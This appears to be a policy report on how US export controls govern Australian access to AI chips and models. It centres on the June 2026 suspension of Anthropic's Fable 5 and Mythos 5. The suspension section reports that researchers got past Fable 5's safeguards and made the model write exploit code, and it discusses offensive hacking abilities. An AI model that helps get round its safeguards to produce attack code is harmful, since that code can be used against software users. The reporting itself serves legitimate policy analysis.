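On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reported that BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement. The announcement could not itself repeal the regulation, though many accounts treat it as the formal repeal. The text remained in the EAR for another eighteen months while BIS declined to enforce its new requirements. BIS formally repealed the rule in *Addressing Remote Access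 to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An interim final rule is binding at once, although the agency still takes comments and may change it.

The repeal ended the country caps and the accompanying special statuses for data-centre operators. It also removed the listing for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). BIS kept the part of the 2025 rule that extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to destinations worldwide. A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Sydney therefore remains subject to US export law after it arrives, including when its owner resells it to another Australian company.

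The repeal took away Australia's advantage over other countries more than its access to chips. The United States Studies Centre had argued that top-group status could draw investment and talent to Australia because many competitors would face quotas. Without the ranking, Australia competes for data centres with almost every other country, and its standing depends more on how Washington continues to judge its politics and security.

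### What Australian buyers need now

An Australian-owned company that buys advanced chips for its own data centre in Australia does not ordinarily need a US licence, because Australia is not among the destinations for which the November 2026 rule requires one. Those destinations are the countries in BIS country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus five that BIS considers especially likely to be used for diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

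Australia is no longer on a list of countries with privileged access. It is now only absent from a list of restricted destinations, and the Commerce Secretary can add a country to that list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

The five new licence requirements also affect Australian companies that operate in Asia. An Australian cloud company needs a licence to move chips from Sydney to Singapore. An American competitor can make the same move without one if the exporter meets reporting requirements, because the rule exempts companies with US headquarters or a US parent. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an Australian operator with universal status could have expanded into Singapore on much the same terms as an American one, except that American companies would have had to keep half their chips in the United States.

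Selling AI chips to Chinese-owned companies requires a US licence, even in Australia. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 for companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The AI Diffusion Rule then moved part of it into a worldwide licence requirement, which BIS stopped enforcing in 2025. That left room for doubt about whether the older restriction still applied. Quartz (2026) reported that the uncertainty was about whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had been able to obtain high-end chips.

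On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the restriction still applied everywhere outside the United States, because it was older than the rule the administration had abandoned. A supplier therefore needs a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's Sydney subsidiary. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

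The Trump administration has also tried to promote exports through the American AI Exports Program, which the president created by executive order in July 2025. Under it, groups of companies can propose "full-stack" packages for particular foreign markets. A package combines chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications, so that the customer buys an American system instead of assembling one from several countries. The government can support selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. Sellers must still comply with export controls, and the order gives no foreign buyer a right to chips or models. The programme probably matters less to Australia than to poorer countries, because Microsoft and AWS are already investing heavily in Australia. A full-stack package would also deepen Australia's dependence on American suppliers,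 which worries Australian officials.

### What Australian data-centre operators must do

The November rule is stricter about who uses the chips than about where they are. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country. BIS has not declared cloud services to be exports in general, but it now requires a licence to supply the chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies from Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness if a supplier deliberately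 avoids finding out.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s. Newer chips score higher, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold. If a Melbourne operator lets a Chinese developer use 400 H100s, it provides about 6.3 million TPP and stays below the threshold. If a linked data centre in Sydney provides another 400, the total is 12.6 million and the operator needs a licence. The rule treats data centres as linked when they share resources and work as one system, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites.

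An operator that bought its chips for Australian customers can come under the rule later if it takes on Chinese customers and passes the threshold. It then needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators already over the threshold when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews these applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

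To comply, an Australian operator has to find out where each large customer has its headquarters and who ultimately owns it. An Australian company number is not enough, because a Chinese parent may own the customer through several other companies. The operator also has to ask resellers who their customers are, since the rule covers indirect access. It must keep a running total of the computing power it provides to restricted companies across linked sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to these companies from the rest.

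An operator also needs to know who will receive advanced chips and where they will go before selling, lending or moving them, including when the buyer is another company in Australia. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS warned about the models customers train. A foreign company that helps a Chinese party train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence may be added to the Entity List even if nobody has broken an export rule, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

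Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier remote-access arrangements "contestable", and an operator that relied on the 2009 advice would have grounds to object. But an Australian company that won that argument would still need American approval, or at least tolerance, to buy its next generation of chips. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system, so careless checks by one Australian operator could make chips harder for the others to get.

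## How US export law reaches an AI model used in Australia

The November 2026 rule governs Australian data centres through the chips inside them, but the US government had already claimed a more direct power over AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter. Commerce can use such a letter to require one company to get a licence for specified transactions without issuing a public rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models or transfer them to any foreign person, including its foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June.

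The department had never before treated the use of an AI model as an export. Whether using a model counts as an export depends on what crosses the border, and that changes when the model moves from a server in Virginia to one in Sydney.

### A request from Sydney to Virginia

Suppose a security analyst at a Sydney bank uses a model hosted in Virginia to check the bank's payment software for flaws. She gets an answer, but the model's weights and source code stay in Virginia.

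In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls. But a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's own foreign engineers. It would not affect the analyst, because she never receives the weights.

The model's answer does cross the border, and it could count as "technology", which US export law defines to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If the model sent back working code for breaking into a computer system, officials could argue that the code was technology and that sending it to Sydney was an export. A summary of the bank's meeting minutes would not qualify. To make this argument, Commerce would have to say which controlled items the answers might help someone make or use, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter listed none.

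Instead, the letter treated access to the model as the export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the letter as forbidding both "sending or taking" the model outside the United States and "release of the model" to a foreign national. The first description doesn't fit because nobody sends the model to the analyst. The second doesn't fit either, because "release" in export law means revealing the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access does not count. The essay concludes that treating a prompt and its reply as a release is "a considerable stretch".

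BIS had also been telling companies something different since 2009, when one asked whether the EAR covered renting out computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that they did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, which Anthropic did not know in June 2026.

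Five years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered an online store whose customers ran programs on the seller's server instead of downloading them. Its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) found "no export of software" when a foreign user sends data to a US server and gets processed data back. It added that technology might still be exported, but did not explain when. Lawyers often cite a third opinion, from 2011, alongside these two, but it has less to do with customers because it concerned a cloud provider's foreign IT staff, as Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) discussed.

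Companies relied on this advice when building their businesses. After the 2014 opinion, the lawyer DeButts (2014) wrote that software providers now had all the information they needed to serve foreign users without export authorisation. All three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

Australian law can do little for the analyst at this stage. It may limit which customer records she puts in her prompt, but the machine, its operator and the government giving the order are all in the United States. The bank could sue the provider for breach of contract, but common-law courts generally won't order a company to do something that is illegal where it has to act, and many service contracts excuse a provider that stops to obey the law. Hyland-Wood, Perrin and Guihot (2026) wrote in *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* that access and control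 during the June shutdown "sat entirely within US jurisdiction", which is right for a model in Virginia.

### The same model in a Sydney data centre

Now suppose an American cloud company copies the weights to its Sydney data centre, so the analyst's requests no longer leave Australia. The copying is an export because the weights have left the United States, even though the sender and the recipient belong to the same corporate group. A subsidiary incorporated in Australia is itself a foreign person under the EAR.

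American-made weights also remain subject to the EAR after they arrive, so US law has a name for almost anything the operator might do with them:

| What happens | Term in US export law | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer copies weights from Virginia to Sydney | Export | The weights leave the United States |
| The Sydney operator gives a copy to another company in Australia | In-country transfer | The copy stays in Australia but has a new user |
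| The operator moves its copy to Singapore | Re-export | The weights go from one foreign country to another |
| An engineer with Indian citizenship studies the weights in Sydney | Deemed re-export | A national of a third country learns the technology |
| The bank's analyst queries the Sydney copy | None, on BIS's 2014 advice | She receives an answer but no software |

Most of these steps need no licence under the published rules. BIS took model weights off its control list in November 2026, and companies can ordinarily send unlisted items to Australia without a licence. BIS can still require a licence for specific models by naming them in an is-informed letter.

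The last row is based on a passage in the 2014 opinion about encryption software on servers abroad. Putting the software there was an export, for which the company could use a licence exemption, but foreign government agencies' later use of it over the network was not a re-export. By that reasoning, copying a model to Sydney is a single export, and the requests that Australians then send to it are not exports. The June letter's reasoning would remove this protection. If access is a transfer, every request to the Sydney copy is an in-country transfer that may need a licence.

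The US government can also act through the company that runs the data centre. According to the 2009 opinion, even a service outside the EAR could break a separate rule that forbids Americans from knowingly helping with certain missile, chemical and biological weapons work. That rule applies to the American person or company, so it can cover a service that uses no American technology. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that the June letter threatened criminal charges. An American parent company that received a similar letter about its Sydney data centre would probably obey it, even if that led to disputes with its Australian customers.

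Australian law can help the bank more when the model runs in Sydney than when it runs on the server in Virginia. Running the model in Sydney breaks no Australian law, so the bank has a better argument that its provider must keep serving it, and an Australian court could give orders to the provider's local subsidiary. Parliament could go further and forbid companies in Australia from cutting off important customers on a foreign government's instructions. A court order or a new law would work best if local staff could keep the model running without the parent company's help, but neither would compel the developer to send the next version.

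Moving the model to Sydney therefore strengthens both governments' legal positions, because it puts a copy within reach of Australian courts and is clearly an export that the United States can regulate.

### The two grounds in the June letter

The June letter cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the EAR, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular transactions when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

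Section 744.22(b) applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list. Commerce therefore did not need to list AI models for the section to cover them, as long as the models were subject to the EAR.

The letter took effect immediately and applied to every foreign national in the world, and it is doubtful that either section supports both. Section 4817 is not confined to a few countries, but paragraph (b)(2)(B) requires interagency consultation and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had completed both steps. Section 744.22(b) lets BIS act immediately and in private, but only against a military-intelligence risk connected to the countries it covers.

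Mayer Brown accepts that public reports about the models' offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the firm says it is "without precedent" to use that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. According to Harvard Law Review, the letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

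Commerce could reply that exempting Australia would give China a way in, because a Chinese intelligence officer might pose as an Australian customer. The department evaluated "diversion risks" when it partly relaxed the controls on 26 June, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The risk of diversion is a good reason to check who Australian customers are, but a poor one for cutting off the Australian Signals Directorate, which the US government already trusts with intelligence.

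Anthropic might also have relied on an exception in section 734.7 for widely available software. Fable 5 was on general release, though Mythos 5 was not. The government could answer that Anthropic had released only access to Fable 5, not the software itself. But this would undermine the government's own case, because the letter depends on treating access to the model as a transfer of the model.

### The Remote Access Security Act

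Congress was already considering a bill to extend export law to remote use, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as evidence that Commerce lacked the power to control remote use. If existing law already covered it, the House had little reason to pass the bill. A court would probably give this argument limited weight, because a bill that only one chamber has passed in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

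The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let Commerce regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located". The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. The definition does not require the connection to cross a border, so it would cover the Sydney analyst whether the server is in Virginia or elsewhere in Sydney, as long as the model is subject to US jurisdiction. This would override the 2014 reasoning that protects users of a copy in Australia.

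The bill would also require Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, including their likely effect on the US economy. It would not exempt allies or require Commerce to consult them. In August 2026, the bill was still in the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

BIS has since regulated remote access to chips without the bill, through its November 2026 rule. Chips are clearly items subject to the EAR, so BIS could control their supply to data centres without having to claim that renting them out was an export. That method does not work for a model on its developer's own servers, because the developer supplies only access.

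### The government's best answer

The government's strongest argument is that a model's answers may themselves be exports of technology. In 2009, BIS advised a company that could not see which programs its customers ran, and warned that different facts might lead to different obligations. Anthropic provides much more than computing power, because its model can find a flaw in a customer's software and write the code to exploit it. BIS left room for the government's argument in its 2014 opinion, which said that a cloud service might export technology even if it exported no software.

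On this view, Commerce could treat working attack code as controlled technology and forbid Anthropic to send it abroad. Blocking all foreign users would need further justification, since most of them never ask for anything dangerous. According to Rozenshtein, Commerce would have to defend the ban as a precaution, needed because Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were reliable enough. Another difficulty is that the letter regulated the models and did not mention individual answers.

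Commerce could also point to distillation, since a rival that collects enough of a model's answers may acquire much of its ability without obtaining the weights. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export. The essay argues that, by the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make model access a release.

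The comparison helps an Australian working in California more than it helps the analyst in Sydney, because the exclusion for object code applies only to deemed exports. A company that sends object code to Australia has made an ordinary export. The analyst's better defence is still that nobody has sent her the model in any form.

There is also a practical argument for the government's position. Someone who uses Photoshop on an American server can do almost everything she could with a copy on her own computer. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* raised this similarity when the 2014 opinion appeared. If export law exists to keep capabilities from rivals, it seems odd to control the copy and ignore the use. That is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but it is less persuasive as an interpretation of the current law, especially after seventeen years of contrary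 advice from BIS.

Based on the published texts, the US government has a strong case for controlling model weights that someone copies to Sydney, a reasonable case for controlling dangerous answers, and a weak case for controlling all use of a model. A court ruling against the government on that last point might not help Australians for long. Hyland-Wood and colleagues expect that the government would change the regulations if it lost.

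The US government might also use the emergency powers behind its financial sanctions. The Treasury already uses them to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the emergency powers law protects trade in "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and according to the Harvard Law Review, the law is an even weaker legal basis than the EAR.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

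A court briefly had the chance to settle the matter after Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June 2026 in the federal court in Washington, DC (No. 1:26-cv-02225). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, and The Next Web (2026) reported that the company had signalled it would also seek an injunction against its enforcement.

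The complaint argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also relied on the emergency powers law's protection for informational materials, although both grounds that lawyers identified in the letter come from export law.

Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, as its lawyers confirmed in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). One of them, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", a question no judge ruled on.

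Anthropic had the most direct interest in a ruling, but it negotiated with the government instead of suing. HSF Kramer, an international law firm, suggests that other companies consider negotiating too because it may be faster. That is sensible for a company that wants its product back on sale. Negotiating also means that Commerce can use the power again before any court has ruled on it, and an Australian customer who loses access next time will have no precedent to rely on.

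### A company letter and a published rule

Commerce already used is-informed letters regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It does not publish the letters, and they often come before a broader public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. In those cases, the letter stopped known types of shipments and buyers while officials wrote the rule, whereas the June letter stopped a service to almost everyone outside the United States.

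A letter takes effect much faster than a rule. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to comply with most of its requirements, whereas Anthropic switched its models off within hours of receiving a letter. A letter is also easier to withdraw. BIS took eighteen months to formally repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, but lifted the controls on Anthropic's models after eighteen days. For an ally, this means that mistaken controls can be lifted quickly, but they can also be reimposed quickly. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June, he reserved the right to "reevaluate and adjust" them, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

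Secrecy makes a letter hard to dispute. Commerce did not publish the June letter, so lawyers had to guess which powers the department was using until Bloomberg printed the text four days later. Secrecy can be justified when publishing the reasons would reveal a dangerous flaw, but Commerce could have named its legal authority without describing how to get around a model's safeguards.

A letter also binds only the company that receives it. Australian users could still use other American models, which limited the damage, but restricting one company makes less sense if other companies' models have the same dangerous abilities. Liccardo's group asked Commerce whether it had tested those models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted. A published rule would ordinarily set a technical threshold, so companies would know the answers in advance.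 Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use 0Y521, a temporary category on its control list, to show all developers which capabilities concern the government.

A rule would also give Australia more opportunities to object. Anyone, including a foreign government, can comment on a proposed rule, and BIS is taking comments on its November chip rule even though it is already in force. A rule can also treat countries differently. The AI Diffusion Rule put Australia in its top group, and Australian officials could have used that text to explain to a supplier why it did not need a licence.

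The June letter had no comment period and no country groups. The Australian government could ask Washington for an exemption through diplomatic channels, but the letter set out no procedure for this. The relief of 26 June covered the organisations listed in an attachment to the second letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American. An Australian engineer at one of them could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but the analyst at the Sydney bank still could not.

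## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

About ten days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic offered Australian organisations Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Since April the company had supplied it only through Project Glasswing, whose members use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Cyber Daily's *Australian organisations to gain access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026) reported on 3 June that another 150 organisations would join the project and that Australia was among the 15 countries involved. Anthropic did not name the Australian members. ASD welcomed an expansion that included "the Australian government and other Australian private companies", according to Insurance Business' *Australia gets AI tool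 too dangerous for public release*.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked requests for dangerous hacking help. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing members.

Anthropic had told US officials several times that the release was coming, and they did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The US government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards, along with Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations.

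### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one, Amazon said. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning.

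The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not explain. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., which was midday on Saturday in Sydney.

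Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut both models down for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. For example, an Australian working in San Francisco connects from the same city as her American colleagues. Hyland-Wood and colleagues note that the order depended on citizenship, which cloud providers don't know.

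The global shutdown may have helped Australians get Fable 5 back sooner. If Anthropic had been able to separate its American users from the others, Americans would have kept the model and had less reason to complain. Instead, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed a letter by Sunday asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

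Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote in the 12 June letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said publicly the next day that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way to bypass the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Sacks said Amodei refused.

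The concern was reasonable because anyone could open a Fable 5 account, and only the safeguards kept users from the full abilities of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

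Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It later reported that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. If so, blocking Fable 5 did not keep that ability from China. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said that the government's response was "way out of line" with what the report contained.

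Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. The tests also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so someone might still be able to use a similar method to get more dangerous help. When Anthropic released the model, it said that somebody would probably find a much broader bypass eventually. The company replied that every developer faces this problem, and argued that no company could release a new model if the government withdrew one whenever someone found a narrow bypass.

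By the end of June Anthropic had added a safeguard that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests. The company fixed the problem within three weeks, which supports Sacks's view that it should have done so when officials first asked. But Anthropic also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre had examined the safeguards from before and after the change and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, it is hard to see why the original safeguards justified an emergency order.

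Neither side's account explains why the order singled out foreigners. An American criminal could use the same bypass, and a Chinese intelligence officer could pose as an American customer. Withdrawing the model from everyone made more sense as a response to a faulty safeguard, and officials had asked for that first. They probably turned to export law because it let them act at once when Anthropic refused. If so, Australians lost access mainly because export law let officials restrict access by nationality, and officials may not have made any judgement about Australia.

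### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, this time allowing it to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use the model, but he did not mention Fable 5.

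Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. Lutnick kept the right to reconsider the decision and reimpose a licence requirement. The table shows who had access at each stage, using US dates.

| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | General public | A small number of Glasswing members |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
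| 26–30 June | No customers | Approved US institutions |
| From 1 July | General public worldwide | Approved US institutions, with other Glasswing members awaiting access |

The approved American institutions therefore regained Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models, before Fable 5, while Australians regained Fable 5 first. Commerce could approve Mythos 5 for a list of organisations it trusted, but Fable 5 was for the public, so officials had to accept its safeguards before anyone could use it again. Anthropic could then restore it to Australians and Americans at the same time.

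Mythos 5 still had few safeguards and went only to selected organisations. After 30 June the June order no longer required a licence to supply it to Australia, but Anthropic said it was continuing to "coordinate with the government" before extending access to more Glasswing members. Some American members were also waiting for access. In practice, Anthropic still wanted the US government's agreement before it gave the model to a foreign agency.

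### What Australian users lost

Australians had no access to Fable 5 from 13 June until 2 July, local time. Hyland-Wood and colleagues wrote that researchers, clinicians and analysts in Australia lost access without warning or a backup plan. The practical damage was probably modest, because the model had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. On the day it happened, the legal AI company Isaacus predicted in *Our response to the US ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that the shutdown would affect few users.

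The same order would have done more harm a year later, once hospitals and banks had built the model into their daily work. Phil Laufenberg, La Trobe University's chief AI officer, warned that any process relying on a revocable model would break with "precisely no warning at all". An organisation can reduce that risk by testing a second model in advance, though a less capable one may not be able to do the same work.

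The order's effect on Australia's access to Mythos is less clear. Information Age's *Australia loses access to Anthropic’s most advanced AI* reported that the US government had "pulled the plug" two weeks after Australian security agencies and critical infrastructure defenders received the model. But those organisations had received Mythos Preview, and the order applied to Mythos 5. According to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*, the order did not explicitly mention the preview, and Anthropic had said that all its other models were unaffected.

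Two American members of Glasswing, Dragos and Cisco, confirmed that they still had the preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency had been invited to join but learned that it would no longer get access. Australia was also foreign but had already joined the programme. ASD may have lost the preview, or kept it and lost only the chance to move to Mythos 5.

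In early July Information Age reported that Australian agencies had not regained access to Mythos. In September Abigail Bradshaw testified that ASD had the most advanced models available. If she was including Mythos, ASD regained access between early July and that hearing. The exact date is not public.

### What the Australian government said and did

If the United States warned Australia about the order, it probably gave less than two days' notice. Amazon raised the alarm on Thursday evening in the United States, which was Friday morning in Australia, and Commerce issued its order at 7:21 a.m. on Saturday, Sydney time. Anthropic had only a few hours' notice. After the order, an ASD spokesperson told Information Age that the agency was working with the United States and other partners on the "implications of frontier AI models", and was committed to continuing its "longstanding collaboration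 on cybersecurity with the US government". Neither remark shows whether ASD knew about the order beforehand.

ASD's statement was also mild and contained no complaint about the order. ASD depends on American intelligence every day and had good reason to raise any objections privately, so the statement is weak evidence of what Australian officials thought. In July, Information Age asked the industry minister, Tim Ayres, and the assistant minister for the digital economy, Andrew Charlton, for comment, but its article quoted neither.

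Earlier in the year, the two ministers had announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, in which the company agreed that any future Australian operations would follow the Australian government's expectations for data centres (Ayres and Charlton, 2026, *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*). The memorandum gave the government a relationship with Anthropic, which was useful for getting into Glasswing. It could not help much in June, because the US government had forbidden Anthropic to serve Australia, although the company was willing to.

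### What alliance membership was worth

Commerce's order had no exemption for members of Five Eyes or AUKUS, so it treated an Australian intelligence officer the same as a Russian one. Britain belongs to both groups, and before the release its AI Security Institute had tested the safeguards at issue, but the order barred the institute's staff too.

Officials could reasonably have said on 12 June that they had no time to write exemptions, but that explanation is less convincing for 26 June. By then, Commerce had spent two weeks in daily talks with Anthropic, and it was able to list more than 100 organisations and provide separately for their foreign employees. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that every approved organisation was from the United States.

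Officials may have had a specific reason to leave foreign organisations until later. Semafor reported that the US government was worried that Mythos had gone to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Checking each foreign member would have taken time, though presumably less for ASD, which the US government already trusted with intelligence. The administration also reportedly had no plans to exempt allies in the G7, a group of large advanced economies that does not include Australia, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

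The exclusion also had a downside for the United States. Australian and American organisations run much of the same software, so ASD can help protect American networks by finding and reporting flaws. Chatham House argued that shutting out allies weakens the evidence and trusted cooperation that governments would need in a shared crisis.

The alliance may still have helped Australia gain access. Australia was one of only 15 countries in the June expansion of Glasswing, and its intelligence ties probably made Anthropic more willing to accept it. The alliance may also have helped ASD regain access after July. But these advantages depended on officials and companies choosing to favour Australia, which the officials who wrote the June order did not do.

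### A hurried order or a lasting policy

Plenty of evidence suggests the order was hurried. The government let Anthropic release Fable 5, then demanded its withdrawal three days later. The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* said the order came "out of the blue". According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the flaw. Commerce lifted it soon after the company added its new safeguard.

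A feud between Anthropic and the administration may have made the order harsher. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic had refused because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who had briefly worked for the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. If the feud contributed, Australian customers of other American developers would face a somewhat lower risk of a similar suspension than the order suggested.

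David Wroe, a senior fellow at ASPI, thought the direction of policy mattered more than the motive. In The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*, he argued that Washington increasingly treats advanced models as "guarded national assets" and may withhold them even from trusted allies. He pointed to reports that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to attack foreign adversaries' networks, which would give the government a reason to restrict access to the model regardless of its view of Anthropic.

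Events later in June support Wroe's reading. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, so the administration's interest extended beyond Anthropic. An official had already told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration before release. To settle the dispute, Anthropic promised designated US government partners expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that the partners could test the models and their safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and the government were also working on a policy framework for similar future cases.

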